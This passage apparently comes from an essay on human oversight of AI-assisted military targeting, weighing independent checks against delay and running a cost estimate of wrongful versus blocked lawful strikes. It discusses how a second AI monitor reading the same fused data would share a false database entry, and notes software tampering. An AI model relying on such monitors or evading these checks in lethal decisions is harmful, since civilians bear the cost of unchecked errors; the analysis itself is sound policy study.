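Criminal law may not make up for the lack of an independent check. Coco points out that an operator who trusted the machine too much to recognise its mistake may lack the state of mind that a war crime requires.

### The case against independent checks

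Target cues help tired crews find things they would otherwise miss. Requiring crews to work only from unprocessed video would remove that benefit, and they would probably miss more children than they do now. A reasonable rule would keep the cues and give crews access to the unprocessed video for a final check before firing.

Delay can also be deadly when troops under fire call for help, because a crew that waits for a second drone may let them die to avoid a risk to someone else. A War on the Rocks article concedes that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The article favors having a second AI system challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the process runs. That could be fast enough, but if the second system reads the same fused data as the first, it will rely on the same false database entry.

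The objection about delay is weaker when a strike isn't urgent. Nearly 9,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran presumably didn't emerge in real time. Checking each of those for 30 seconds would have taken one person about 75 hours in total, and could have been done before any aircraft took off. Reviewing a recent satellite image takes longer than 30 seconds, but even checks many times that length would have been feasible.

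As a commander, I would find it hardest to answer the objection that better software may prevent more wrongful strikes than any check on it. If 50 of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrongful and good filtering removes 40 of them, an independent check that catches half of the remaining ten stops five wrongful strikes. If the check also blocks 5 per cent of the 950 lawful strikes, or about 48, it blocks nearly ten lawful strikes for each wrongful one it stops. Counting a wrongful strike as ten times as bad as a blocked lawful one, the check does only slightly more good than harm.

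That calculation covers only accidental errors, and a good record is no protection once somebody has tampered with the software. Random audits and a plain monitor prevent few lawful strikes because neither requires a crew to wait for agreement, so they are easier to justify than a rule that two sources must always agree. A small-drone pilot can't use either in the last twenty seconds of an approach, so the check has to come before launch or by radio from the crew watching through the second drone.
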